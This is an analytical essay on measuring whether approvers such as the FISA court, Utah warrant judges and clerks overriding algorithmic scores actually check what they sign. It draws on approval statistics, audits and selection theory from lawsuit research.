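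Proposals that never reach the approver rarely leave a record. An exception is a 1997 FBI request for surveillance of a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Justice Department lawyers decided that the draft did not meet the legal standard and would not send it to the court. After the FBI complained to the Attorney General, her department had another official review the draft. According to *The FISA "Appeal" August 1997*, a chapter of the department's later inquiry into the case, he thought it was a "close case" but not close enough to give her for signature.

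So someone was holding back borderline requests, as Clarke's argument requires. The inquiry also concluded that the lawyers had been wrong and the draft was good enough, though the Attorney General sided with the lawyers. If the inquiry was right, selection before review also produces false rejections, which don't appear in a court's statistics.

### The theory from lawsuits

Clarke took the idea of selection from research on which lawsuits go to trial. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach court are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain how their model works. Each case has a position on a line, and the plaintiff wins if it lies beyond a fixed point, the legal standard. Neither side knows the exact position, so each makes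 an estimate with some error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) / damages

where the costs are those of both sides together. Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a trial would cost $20,000 more than a settlement. The parties then go to trial only if their estimates are more than 20 percentage points apart.

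If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, she puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation less favourable to her puts it at 16%. The gap is 34 points, and they go to trial. If she thinks the case falls two standard deviations short of the standard, she puts her chance at about 2%, and a defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts it at 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but they settle because both expect her to lose.

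Trials therefore tend to be close cases. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the cases that still reach trial fall closer to the legal standard, about half on each side, so plaintiffs win about half of them however strict that standard is. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that this holds in the limit when both sides have equal stakes.

A one-sided application has no defendant to disagree with the applicant, who alone decides what to drop, so the success rate moves towards 100% instead of 50%. In either setting, a stricter judge may leave the rate unchanged. Applicants stop filing the requests that have become hopeless, and the court still approves nearly all the rest. Clarke therefore warned that even reforms that satisfied the court's fiercest critics might not change its approval rate.

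The theory's general claim, that selection happens, has held up well in tests where researchers could see the cases that normally go unobserved. Klerman and Lee describe one from the thirteenth century, when judges began to take jury verdicts in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had. In a modern test, medical experts read the files of malpractice claims. Only 10% of claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims that involved no error. However, a study of New York injury cases found almost no difference between settlements and expected trial awards.

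The 50% prediction has only modest support. Priest and Klein also believed that selection was strong enough to make win rates uninformative about the law or the judges, but Klerman and Lee reject this. In one study they cite, researchers expected recessions to bring weaker employment discrimination claims, because people who cannot find new work are more likely to sue. Plaintiffs did win less often in recessions, so selection was only partial.

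Changes in an approval rate can show whether an approver is sensitive to the quality of proposals much better than a steady rate of 99% can. If proposals suddenly get worse and proposers have not had time to adjust, a sensitive approver should reject more of them.

### Does selection explain the rate?

Clarke tested his argument by looking at other courts that hear from only one side. Judges approved 99.93% of the 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps that state and federal agencies made between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests (99.6%) for delayed-notice search warrants, which let the police search a place and tell the owner later. That rate has barely changed since. In the year to September 2023, judges denied 73 of 16,987 requests and approved the other 99.6%, including 33 with modifications, according to the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search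 Warrant Report 2023*.

These figures show that the surveillance court's approval rate is not unusual. They are also evidence against some rival explanations for that rate. A former judge of the court attributed it to the low legal standard that requests must meet, but delayed-notice warrants require an extra justification for the delay and are approved about as often.

The comparison courts, however, might be rubber stamps too. Clarke calls this objection "credible", but answers that it would then apply to one-sided hearings in general and would be no reason to single out one court. That is a fair reply to people who were attacking only the surveillance court. But it leaves open whether judges are checking these requests, and extends that question to other one-sided hearings.

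Selection can explain a high approval rate only if the court would reject bad requests, which is the point in dispute. Agencies avoid filing requests that would lose, but if the court approves everything, no request would lose, and the agency can file whatever it wants. An approval rate close to 100% could therefore mean that the court is strict and the agency files only requests it expects to pass, or that the court is lax and the agency knows it does not need to screen its requests.

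Clarke's conclusion that the approval rate alone is poor evidence of neglect still holds. Suppose a careful court with well-informed applicants had a 90% chance of showing an approval rate above 99%, and a rubber-stamping court had a 99% chance. Someone who was 50% confident that a court was a rubber stamp should become about 52% confident after seeing such a rate. For the same reason, a court's defenders cannot use the rate as good evidence of diligence.

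Trends in approval rates have the same weakness. The yearly figures in *Title III Wiretap Orders*, compiled by the privacy research group EPIC, show that judges denied 15 criminal wiretap requests from 1968 to 1975 and authorized 5,035, a rejection rate of 0.3%. From 2011 to 2018 they denied 10 and authorized 27,323, a rate of 0.04%. Police and prosecutors may have learned what judges wanted, or judges may have got used to saying yes, and either change would lower the rejection rate.

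The costs in Clarke's first step may also help less than he suggests. Some costs discourage requests that are useless to the agency, but not necessarily requests that the law forbids. According to the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, the average wiretap cost $92,963 to install and monitor, which an agency pays only after a judge approves the request. That expense is a good reason not to tap the phone of someone uninteresting, but it doesn't discourage an agency from seeking a wiretap on someone it is interested in when the evidence is too weak.

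Applicants may also be careful because of someone other than the approver. When prosecutors use a wiretap in a criminal trial, the defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude the recordings, so a weak application might pass the first judge and still ruin the case months later. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2023) notes that foreign intelligence orders have not faced this kind of later challenge. Clarke mentions the difference in a footnote, but it weakens his main comparison. Police could be writing good criminal wiretap requests because they fear the defence lawyer, and they would then keep doing so even if the approving judge signed everything unread. The surveillance court's applicants have less of that fear, so a similar approval rate there needs another explanation.

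Clarke's less extreme examples may support him better. Connecticut courts approved 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between 2009 and 2013, and the U.S. patent office approved 92% of one-sided requests to re-examine patents. A person seeking protection from a violent partner has probably never applied before and has no staff lawyer to pass on the judge's preliminary view. Such applicants fail more often than the FBI does, as expected if selection depends on knowing the approver. The comparison is loose, since the legal tests differ and refusing a restraining order may cause severe harm.

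### A feared reviewer who does nothing

An approver who reads nothing can still deter bad proposals if proposers believe the approver reads them. Suppose again that a refusal hurts a proposer four times as much as an approval helps her, and ignore the burden of applying. She will then hold back a proposal she knows to be bad if she thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%.

Rubber-stamping can last when proposers hold back their bad proposals, because they never find out whether the approver would have rejected them. The approver signs everything, but nearly everything submitted deserves approval, so both sides have reason to think the review is working.

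A reviewer's honest mistakes weaken the deterrent effect of review. Suppose a proposer thinks there is a 90% chance that the reviewer is careful and catches 60% of bad proposals, and a 10% chance that the reviewer is idle and catches none. She therefore estimates the catch rate at 54%, well above what it takes to deter her from submitting bad proposals. Then she learns that a proposal approved last month contained a serious error. She becomes a little less confident that the reviewer is careful, because a careful reviewer would miss such an error 40% of the time and an idle one would always miss it. After three such discoveries, her estimate of the catch rate is down to 22%. After a fourth, it is 11%, which is too low to deter her.

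If 1 proposal in 100 contains a serious slip, that takes about 400 proposals, assuming she notices every slip afterwards. The fear could last for years in an office where people rarely look back at old proposals, or where staff leave before they learn much. It could end quickly if proposers tell each other what they have seen.

Fear of rejection cannot stop proposers from submitting flaws they are unable to recognise, and an outsider can use those flaws to detect an idle reviewer. If experts re-read 500 approved proposals and find five that were clearly bad, and the reviewer has never rejected or returned anything, then the reviewer caught none of the bad proposals in that batch. A reviewer who usually catches half of such flaws would have only a 3% chance of missing all five. If the experts find nothing wrong, the result shows that the proposers were good, but not whether the reviewer would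 have caught a bad proposal.

An outsider could also look for times when fear of the reviewer doesn't lead proposers to screen their own proposals. New proposers may not know the reviewer's reputation, and experienced ones may have no time to screen during a sudden rush of work. More bad proposals then arrive than usual. A reviewer who had been reading all along would reject more of them, while one who had been relying on reputation would keep approving at the old rate. An organisation that cannot wait for such a time can plant a few flawed proposals itself.

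## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval record

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court denied only 11 of about 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. Clarke's selection argument explains how a careful court could have such a record, but it doesn't establish that this court is careful. Since 2013, the judges and the government have published more information about how the approval rate comes about, including figures on draft requests, and government auditors have examined some of the applications that the court approved.

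Congress created the court in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and the Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the federal trial courts. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the U.S. intelligence agencies, sets out the test for tapping a target's communications. A judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, the phone line or account to be tapped.

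The judge hears only the government, and the target can seldom contest the order later.

### From draft to final application

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in a July letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

1. The government submits a near-final draft, the "read copy", at least seven days before it wants a ruling, except in emergencies.
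2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses.
3. The judge on duty that week reads both documents and forms a preliminary view. The judge may be ready to approve, or may want conditions, more information or a hearing.
4. The staff lawyer passes this view on. The government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it.
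5. The judge rules on the final version, if there is one.

The approval rate of over 99% that newspapers quoted came from the Attorney General's annual figures, which count only the fifth step. In October, Walton (2013) gave a first figure for the earlier steps. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, either to the information the government had given or to the powers it received. Corrected typing errors did not count. Walton had "every reason to believe" that the three months were typical, but he warned that it "can be a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it, and the court was making those judgments about its own work.

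If sending a draft back for changes counts as rejecting it, the judges rejected 24.4% of drafts. A rate that high is unlikely from judges who sign everything unread, but it is much weaker evidence about their catch rate. If 24.4% or fewer of the drafts were bad, the judges could have caught all of the bad ones or none of them.

Walton added that judges who handle criminal wiretaps work from drafts in much the same way. Clarke's comparison of the two approval rates is therefore fairer than it might look, since both rates leave out a draft stage. But this omission also means we cannot use the wiretap rate to measure how strict either set of judges is.

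### Two approval rates for the same year

Department of Justice (2026) gives figures for 2025 on both bases. The government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, and 250 of them asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and changed the orders in eight. On this basis, the approval rate is 100%, and the court approved 97% of the requests without changes.

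The other count comes from the court system's administrators and covers proposed applications. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 (61%) as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The two totals differ by three, the same as the number denied in full, so the government probably dropped those three after hearing the judge's preliminary view, which would have kept them out of the count of final applications.

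Both sets of figures are correct. The count of final applications measures how often the government loses once it files, while the other count measures how often it gets what it first asked for. The second count is the better guide to counterfactual sensitivity, but it still omits requests that Justice Department lawyers refused to send to the court and drafts that the government withdrew for reasons of its own.

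How much the 61% means depends on what "modified" covers. According to the definitions that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts prints with its figures, a judge modifies an order by, for example,

- adding or changing a duty to report back to the court,
- changing the description of the target, the account or the property,
- changing the privacy rules for handling what the agency collects, or
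- shortening the period of surveillance.

These changes count equally in the statistics, even though one might save an innocent person from months of surveillance and another might add a paragraph of paperwork. A case counts as a partial denial if a judge approves some targets or methods and refuses others.

The definition also excludes cases in which the judge's questions lead the government to add facts that support probable cause but the proposed order stays the same. Asking for missing evidence is among the most useful things an approver can do, so the published figure omits some important corrections even though it includes some trivial ones. It also can't be compared directly with Walton's 24.4%, which included changes to the government's information.

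A 2015 law requires these fuller reports, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* lists one for every year since. The 2024 report covers 352 applications of several types. The table includes only those for electronic surveillance, physical search or both, so that they can be compared with the 257 in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
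|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Undecided at year's end | 1 | not given |

The share of applications that the court changed or refused rose from 26% to 39%, too large a jump to put down to chance if each application was decided separately. The figures fit several explanations and can't separate them. Applications may have got worse, or judges stricter. A 2024 law required the court to appoint lawyers to review applications under specific guidelines, and those lawyers may have found more to object to. Judges may also have adopted one new reporting duty and attached it to dozens of similar orders.

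### Two refusals in 2025

Published opinions show what the judges objected to, which approval counts do not. In January 2025 the court refused to let the FBI use a surveillance technique that remains classified. According to ODNI (2025), the court refused because the government had not shown probable cause to believe that each of the "facilities" it wanted to monitor was being used, or was about to be used, by a foreign power or its agent. The case raised new legal questions, and the court had appointed an outside adviser to argue them.

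The tally of 250 approvals out of 250 omits this refusal. The application may have been the one still undecided at the end of 2024, or the FBI may never have filed it in final form. Either way, someone who saw only the Justice Department's count of final applications would conclude that the court refused no electronic surveillance that year.

The other refusal concerned Section 702 of the Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. The court instead reviews the government's certification, which describes a category of intelligence, and its rules for choosing targets and handling the results. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade, and the government asked for a new certification to cover it.

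On 20 February 2025 the court declined to approve the package. The judge found most of it lawful but objected to the rules for the National Security Agency and the CIA, as ODNI (2025) explains. The statute requires information about Americans to be *necessary* to a foreign intelligence purpose, not merely related to it, and the agencies' rules left out that standard. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the new version on 9 April, according to ODNI (2026).

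The judge found a specific defect, stopped the version that contained it, and approved a version without it, so the government got its drug certification seven weeks late. A sensitive approver with an effective veto would behave this way, at least towards this kind of flaw. The case also shows that a count of proposals is a poor measure of what is at stake. A table of approvals and denials gives a certification the same weight as a request to tap one person's phone, but the court issued three Section 702 orders in 2025, and the programme had about 350,000 targets that year.

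### A judge's defence and the critics' reply

James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021 and was once its presiding judge, defended it at a privacy conference in March 2026. His main evidence was that judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target will use a particular computer and not his wife, or that a contact wasn't innocent.

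These examples are better evidence than the percentage. Both questions concern probable cause, and a judge who asks them is looking for flaws in the application. But the examples come from a judge's memory of his own court, and outsiders have little to check them against. Boasberg said that in a routine case he signs the order and writes no opinion, so there is "not much there to be published".

Critics in 2026 have focused on Section 702. In March the court renewed the programme in an opinion that the government has kept secret. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the judge found serious problems with the tools that agencies use to filter searches for people who have been in touch with foreign targets. The legal deadline for publishing the opinion passed on 13 September. On 24 November EPIC, which says the opinion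 describes "major compliance problems", sued for its release.

The critics say that the judge noticed the problems and the programme continued anyway, which is a different complaint from the old one about the approval rate. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms for responsibility, such a court would be receptive to reasons for refusing but not reactive to them. That reading could be unfair, because the statute lets a judge who finds a defect give the government 30 days to correct it, and the judge may have imposed conditions that address every problem described in the opinion. Neither side can show which description is right until the opinion is released.

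### Bad applications that the court approved

Boasberg and the critics disagree about how the judges handle problems they know about. To learn what the judges miss, someone has to find bad applications among those they approved. Two inquiries by the Justice Department's Inspector General did this, and together they come close to an unplanned test of the court.

The first inquiry, in 2019, concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI obtained an order to monitor him and then three renewals. The inquiry found significant errors or omissions in all four applications, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021).

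Some of them concerned Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports the FBI relied on. The applications gave the impression that prosecutors had found his past information reliable enough to use in court, and they overstated how much of it the FBI had confirmed. Steele's FBI handler told the inquiry that he would not have approved this description, but nobody had shown it to him, although FBI rules required it. Steele's main source later contradicted him on several critical points in interviews with the FBI, but the FBI still relied on Steele's reports in the renewals. The inquiry concluded that the court had not received complete and accurate information and so could not meaningfully assess probable cause.

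The court approved all four applications, but they count as little more than one test of its review. A renewal repeats much of the application before it, and a judge who had no way to see the problem the first time was unlikely to see it the fourth. If the four had been independent tests, a court that normally caught half of such cases would have missed all four only 6% of the time. The Inspector General also chose to study these applications because there was already reason for concern, so they can't be used to estimate how common such applications are.

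The second inquiry covered a wider set of applications. In 2001, after the court complained of errors in 75 applications, the FBI introduced a checking routine called the Woods Procedures. The case agent must assemble a file with documents supporting each factual statement in the application, and a supervisor must review the file and sign a form.

In early 2020, auditors visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 applications about Americans and U.S. residents that the court had approved between October 2014 and September 2019. The FBI could not find the original supporting file for four of them. The auditors found an average of about 20 apparent problems in each of the other 25. After FBI and Justice Department lawyers reviewed these problems and made their own checks, the department notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It classed four of the errors, in three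 applications, as material.

FBI policy defines material facts as those "relevant to the outcome of the probable cause determination", and Justice Department lawyers decide whether a mistake could have influenced the judge. The department said that none of the 209 errors, including the four material ones, had undermined a finding of probable cause. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General made no judgement of its own on either point, so the only assessment of how much the errors mattered comes from the department that filed the applications.

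Most of the 205 other errors were small, including 42 wrong dates and 38 typing mistakes, but a few seem more serious. One application said that the target had returned from the country whose spying worried the FBI, but according to the supporting file the target had been on a different continent. The department classified this as an error that could not have influenced a judge.

Of the 29 applications in the audit's sample, the court approved at least three bad ones if "bad" means containing a material error, but none, by the department's reckoning, if it means lacking probable cause. Neither figure can be extrapolated to the 3,399 applications of this kind in those five years, because the auditors chose their sample by judgement and not at random. Even a random sample of 29 with no bad applications would be compatible with nearly 10% of all such applications being bad.

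Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of approved applications are bad. If a court changes 25 out of 100 drafts and then approves nearly all of them, it has missed about 10 bad ones and caught at most 25, so its catch rate is at most about 70%. If only full refusals count as catches, and the court refuses one draft in 100, the limit is about 9%. Most of the argument between the court's defenders and its critics is over how many of the changes should count as catches.

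### What the judge could have seen

The four material errors are more instructive than the total, because they differ in whether a careful reader could have caught them.

One application reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had done so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Another said the target supported a particular group, when the file showed support for a cause. A third stated that the target was using a financial account as of a certain date, although some of the evidence was several years older. Reading the applications closely would not have exposed these errors, because each sentence would have looked the same had it been accurate.

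The fourth error was visible in the application itself, which drew on two confidential informants but included the required statement of reliability for only one. A staff lawyer with a checklist could have spotted the omission, but the court approved the application anyway. This is a single instance, and the second informant may not have mattered much, but it is the only one of the four errors that points to a lapse in the court's review rather than a lack of information.

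The refusals of 2025 fit this pattern. In both cases, the flaw was in the documents the court had. The judge could find the defect in the drug certification by comparing the wording of the agencies' rules with the statute. For the FBI's technique, the court could apply a legal test to a description of what the FBI wanted to monitor. In the Page case, however, the decisive facts were in FBI records that the judge never received. A court can be good at detecting requests that go beyond the law and still have a d′ close to zero for facts that the applicant left out.

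In the court's defense, judges can ask for more than the file they receive, as Boasberg's examples show. A question about how Steele knew what he claimed to know might have exposed the contradictions. This gives judges an advantage over an approver who can only say yes or no. But asking helps only if the judge suspects something and the people answering know the truth and report it. In the Page case, the FBI did not consult the agent who knew that the description of Steele was wrong.

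The court does respond when it learns of such facts. The auditors published their early findings on 30 March 2020, and four days later the court ordered the government to work out which of the 29 applications contained material errors and whether any of the court's approvals were invalid. The weakness therefore seems to lie more in the information the judges receive than in their willingness to act on it.

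The audit probably understates that weakness because the auditors checked whether documents supported the statements in each application, not whether it omitted relevant facts. The later review by government lawyers added some omissions to the total, but the Woods Procedures concern the accuracy of what an application contains. An application could comply with them fully and still omit an interview that would have changed the judge's decision.

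### An outside advocate

One proposed remedy is to have someone argue against the government. In 2013 the law gave the court no way to invite opposing arguments, as Walton told the Senate. Yahoo was the only outsider that had argued against a government demand on its merits. It refused to comply with a demand in 2007 and got a hearing because the government took it to court.

The court can now call on an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", an expert who may argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology. It must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The 2024 law extended this duty to Section 702 certifications, with an exception for undue delay, and allowed more than one amicus per case. In 2024, the court and the court that hears its appeals made seven such appointments, of five people,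 covering at most seven matters in a year with more than 350 applications.

The prospect of facing an advocate may also deter requests, if the government would rather drop a doubtful legal theory than defend it against an opponent. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts the cases in which the government abandoned or changed a proposal after learning that the court was considering appointing an advocate, and there were none in 2024.

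Under the rules, the court appoints advocates for cases that raise difficult legal questions, which the judges already seem to handle best. An application like those for Page depends on facts, and the court doesn't have to appoint an advocate for it. Even if it had to, an advocate who saw only the government's file would know no more than the judge about what the file left out. She might ask more hostile questions, which would help somewhat, but to catch omissions reliably she would need access to the FBI's own records.

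### Checking approved applications afterwards

Auditors have that access, so they could find errors that the judges could not. Justice Department lawyers have long checked a sample of applications against the supporting files, but they used to tell the FBI in advance which ones they would examine. After the Page inquiry, they said they would stop giving notice. In May 2020 they also began a second kind of review, in which they look for material facts that an application left out.

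An audit comes too late to protect the person under surveillance and cannot replace a veto. It mainly affects the next application. The 2024 law requires applicants to certify that an application is accurate and complete and to include any information they know of that might favour the target. It also requires that officials who deliberately mislead the court be suspended or dismissed. These penalties deter officials only if someone might detect the offence. The judge has almost no chance of detecting omissions, so that task falls to auditors.

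ODNI's April 2026 report lists these duties among the law's reforms, but Congress may soon revisit the subject. Section 702 expired in June. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to renew it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants it renewed by then because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards.

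Audits could also measure the quality of the court's review, though nobody has designed one for that purpose. The court ruled on about 250 final applications in 2025. If auditors drew 100 a year at random, compared each with the FBI's whole case file, and found none after three years that deserved refusal, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of approvals were bad. They would also need to count the bad drafts that the judges stopped. Auditors with the right clearance may be able to do this from the court's own records. In 2013 the court was keeping its staff lawyers' written analysis of every application, along with the judge's notes, so that whoever handled a renewal could see what had worried the last judge.

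## Audits of rejections, overrides and review time

The Inspector General's auditors re-examined applications that the surveillance court had approved and found errors the court had missed. Most organisations that want to know whether their approvers are checking start with audits that take less work. The table lists four kinds of audit. An override, in the second row, is a person's rejection of a machine's output.

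| Audit | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Count the rejections | A log of decisions | That the approver sometimes says no |
| Compare the override rate with a known error rate | The log, and an independent estimate of how many proposals are bad | The highest catch rate the approver could have |
| Give a random sample of approved proposals to a second reader who doesn't know the first decision | The files | Misses, if the second reader can recognise them |
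| Examine traces, such as review time and differences between approvers | Timestamps and approvers' names | That some files went unread, or that approvers apply different standards |

A rejection-rate audit uses only the first or second of these. Some auditors also read the rejected files. They can find good proposals that the approver wrongly refused, but they can't find misses, because the bad proposals that got through are in the approved files.

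Complaints and appeals have the same bias, because someone wrongly refused a loan has a reason to complain and someone wrongly granted one does not. A bank that learns about its loan officers mainly from appeals will hear that they are too strict and may respond by making them more lenient.

### Search warrants in Utah

When a police officer in Utah applies for a search warrant electronically, the system records, to the second, when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. More than 3,200 officers filed them, and nearly 120 judges reviewed them.

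Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew. With those included, judges approved 90% on first submission, denied 6%, and did not rule on the other 4%. Officers could revise and resubmit an application, and they submitted one seventeen times.

On first review, the judges rejected about 7% of the applications they ruled on, counting those they sent back. Most of these were later approved. Either the officers had fixed them or the judges had changed their minds, but nobody can now tell which, because Utah keeps only the approved versions. The state's public safety department told the researchers that it deletes applications after 21 days, although its training material gives a retention period of six months.

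The median review took three minutes, and judges decided 3,684 applications, more than one in ten, within a minute. The median was almost seven minutes for denials and under three for approvals. The electronic system probably didn't cause the haste. In an earlier study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings in 1980 and recorded a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

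Whether three minutes is enough depends on what the judge has to read. The median approved affidavit, the officer's sworn statement, has 979 words. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so reading all of it takes just over four minutes. The part that sets out the facts has a median of only 465 words, which takes about two minutes. The rest is standard wording and a summary of the officer's career.

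The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. That seems right for the full text, though a judge who skipped the standard wording would typically have had time to read the facts. Many approvals were too quick even for that. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time raid, based on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument. Reading all of it would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute.

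The correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time also looks worse for the judges than it is. It was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo said that this "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading". But a few extreme values can distort a correlation. Even after the researchers removed 17 reviews that had lasted more than 60 hours, the longest remaining approval had taken 43 hours, presumably because someone had left the file open. Extreme values affect medians much less. The study's appendix gives median lengths and review times by type of crime, and the last column here divides one by the other.

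| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 663 | 1:59 | 334 |
| Drug | 1,161 | 3:12 | 363 |
| Property | 1,198 | 3:35 | 334 |
| Violent | 1,255 | 3:35 | 350 |
| Other | 1,335 | 3:26 | 389 |
| Vice and morals | 1,392 | 3:51 | 362 |

Judges spent about twice as long on the types of case whose affidavits were twice as long. This may be because those cases were more serious, not because judges read every word, but the pattern would be unlikely if judges paid no attention to the cases. When de Figueiredo and colleagues held other factors constant, they also found that judges spent about one extra second for every ten extra words.

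A very short review time can prove that nobody read the whole file, but a long one is weak evidence that somebody did, because the recorded time also includes time the judge spends editing the warrant or dealing with interruptions.

### What the approved warrants contained

Speed matters less if the judges were right, so the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. They expected most to be sound, since police have reasons to write good applications and the legal standard is low. Most were, but "several" had very thin grounds or none. In one case, police found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from two people in the car, without explaining what the DNA would show. In another affidavit, police gave good evidence against one internet subscriber but asked to search everyone who lived at the address.

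They then read 40 of the 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out resubmissions and applications to test drivers' blood. These affidavits were no shorter than usual, with a median of 1,008 words. In one case, the officer had apparently filled in the form incorrectly, and the judge approved the warrant in 39 seconds. It let police seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without naming an owner or a place. The mistake probably did no harm, but anyone who read the whole warrant would have noticed it.

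The study doesn't say how many of the 231 warrants should have failed. If 7 (3%) should have, the judges caught at most about 71% of bad warrants on first submission, even if every denial was correct. If 23 should have, the limit falls to about 43%. We also can't tell whether the one-minute approvals contained more bad warrants than the rest, so although we know some quick approvals were careless, we can't conclude that quick approvals are more likely to be wrong.

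The readers also knew that a judge had approved every warrant they saw. They could not have mixed in denied warrants as a precaution, because those no longer existed.

### Differences between judges

Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%. Suppose two judges receive equally good applications, and one refuses none while the other refuses 20%. If both reviewed the same 100 applications, they would disagree on about 20, and one of them would be wrong each time. Together they would make at least that many mistakes, but the comparison can't show how many were the stricter judge's.

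The Utah judges may not have received equally good applications. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they did this mainly with weak applications, lenient judges received worse applications than strict ones, and the difference in approval rates understates the difference in standards. The denial records also lacked judges' names, so the researchers inferred them from the duty rota and had to leave out two of the eight districts.

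De Figueiredo and colleagues give two reasons for not calling the process pure rubber-stamping, which are that judges differ from one another and that they refuse some applications. Neither is enough on the definition used here, because a judge who refused 5% of applications at random would also differ from one who refused 20% at random. The researchers considered random refusal and found it implausible. They are probably right about Utah, where judges must give a reason for each denial and a judge who wanted to save effort would simply approve. Judges also spend longer on denials, which suggests that they were responding to something in the file. The researchers conclude that judges catch the worst applications and miss subtler faults. This fits the evidence well, though nobody has measured how often judges do either.

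Utah's judiciary disputes the study. In a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and the researchers had chosen not to correct them. By the judiciary's count, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

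That figure and the three-minute median can both be true. If nine reviews take 3 minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the average is 12 minutes and the median is 3. The study's average was about 9 minutes without the 17 longest reviews and nearly 23 minutes with them. The median is the better guide to how a typical warrant is handled.

The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the published part of the statement doesn't identify the errors. It may refer to a fault some judges had described, in which the software logged them out halfway through a review. If the clock then restarted, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they admit that their version of the data would probably not have shown it.

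### Officials who review an algorithm's output

When the proposer is an algorithm, the usual measure is the override rate. One of the lowest on record comes from Poland, where job centres began using a computer score in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished the whole scheme in 2019.

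How damning the override rate is depends on how often the score was wrong. If the score put 5% of people in the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most 12% of the mistakes. If it was wrong for only 0.6%, they could have corrected nearly all of them. The override rate alone can't distinguish these two cases, which call for opposite reforms.

It is unclear even what counts as an error in a risk forecast. RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. If a prisoner rated high-risk never reoffends, the rating may still have been right, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain may be right even if the day stays dry. To check a score, a competent person would have to rate the same prisoner from the same information without seeing the score.

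An override rate also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to change. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence faces. The Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) found that officers kept the automatic score about 95% of the time. They could raise the score but not lower it, so their overrides could correct only underestimates. The audit predates VioGén 2, which Spain introduced in 2025.

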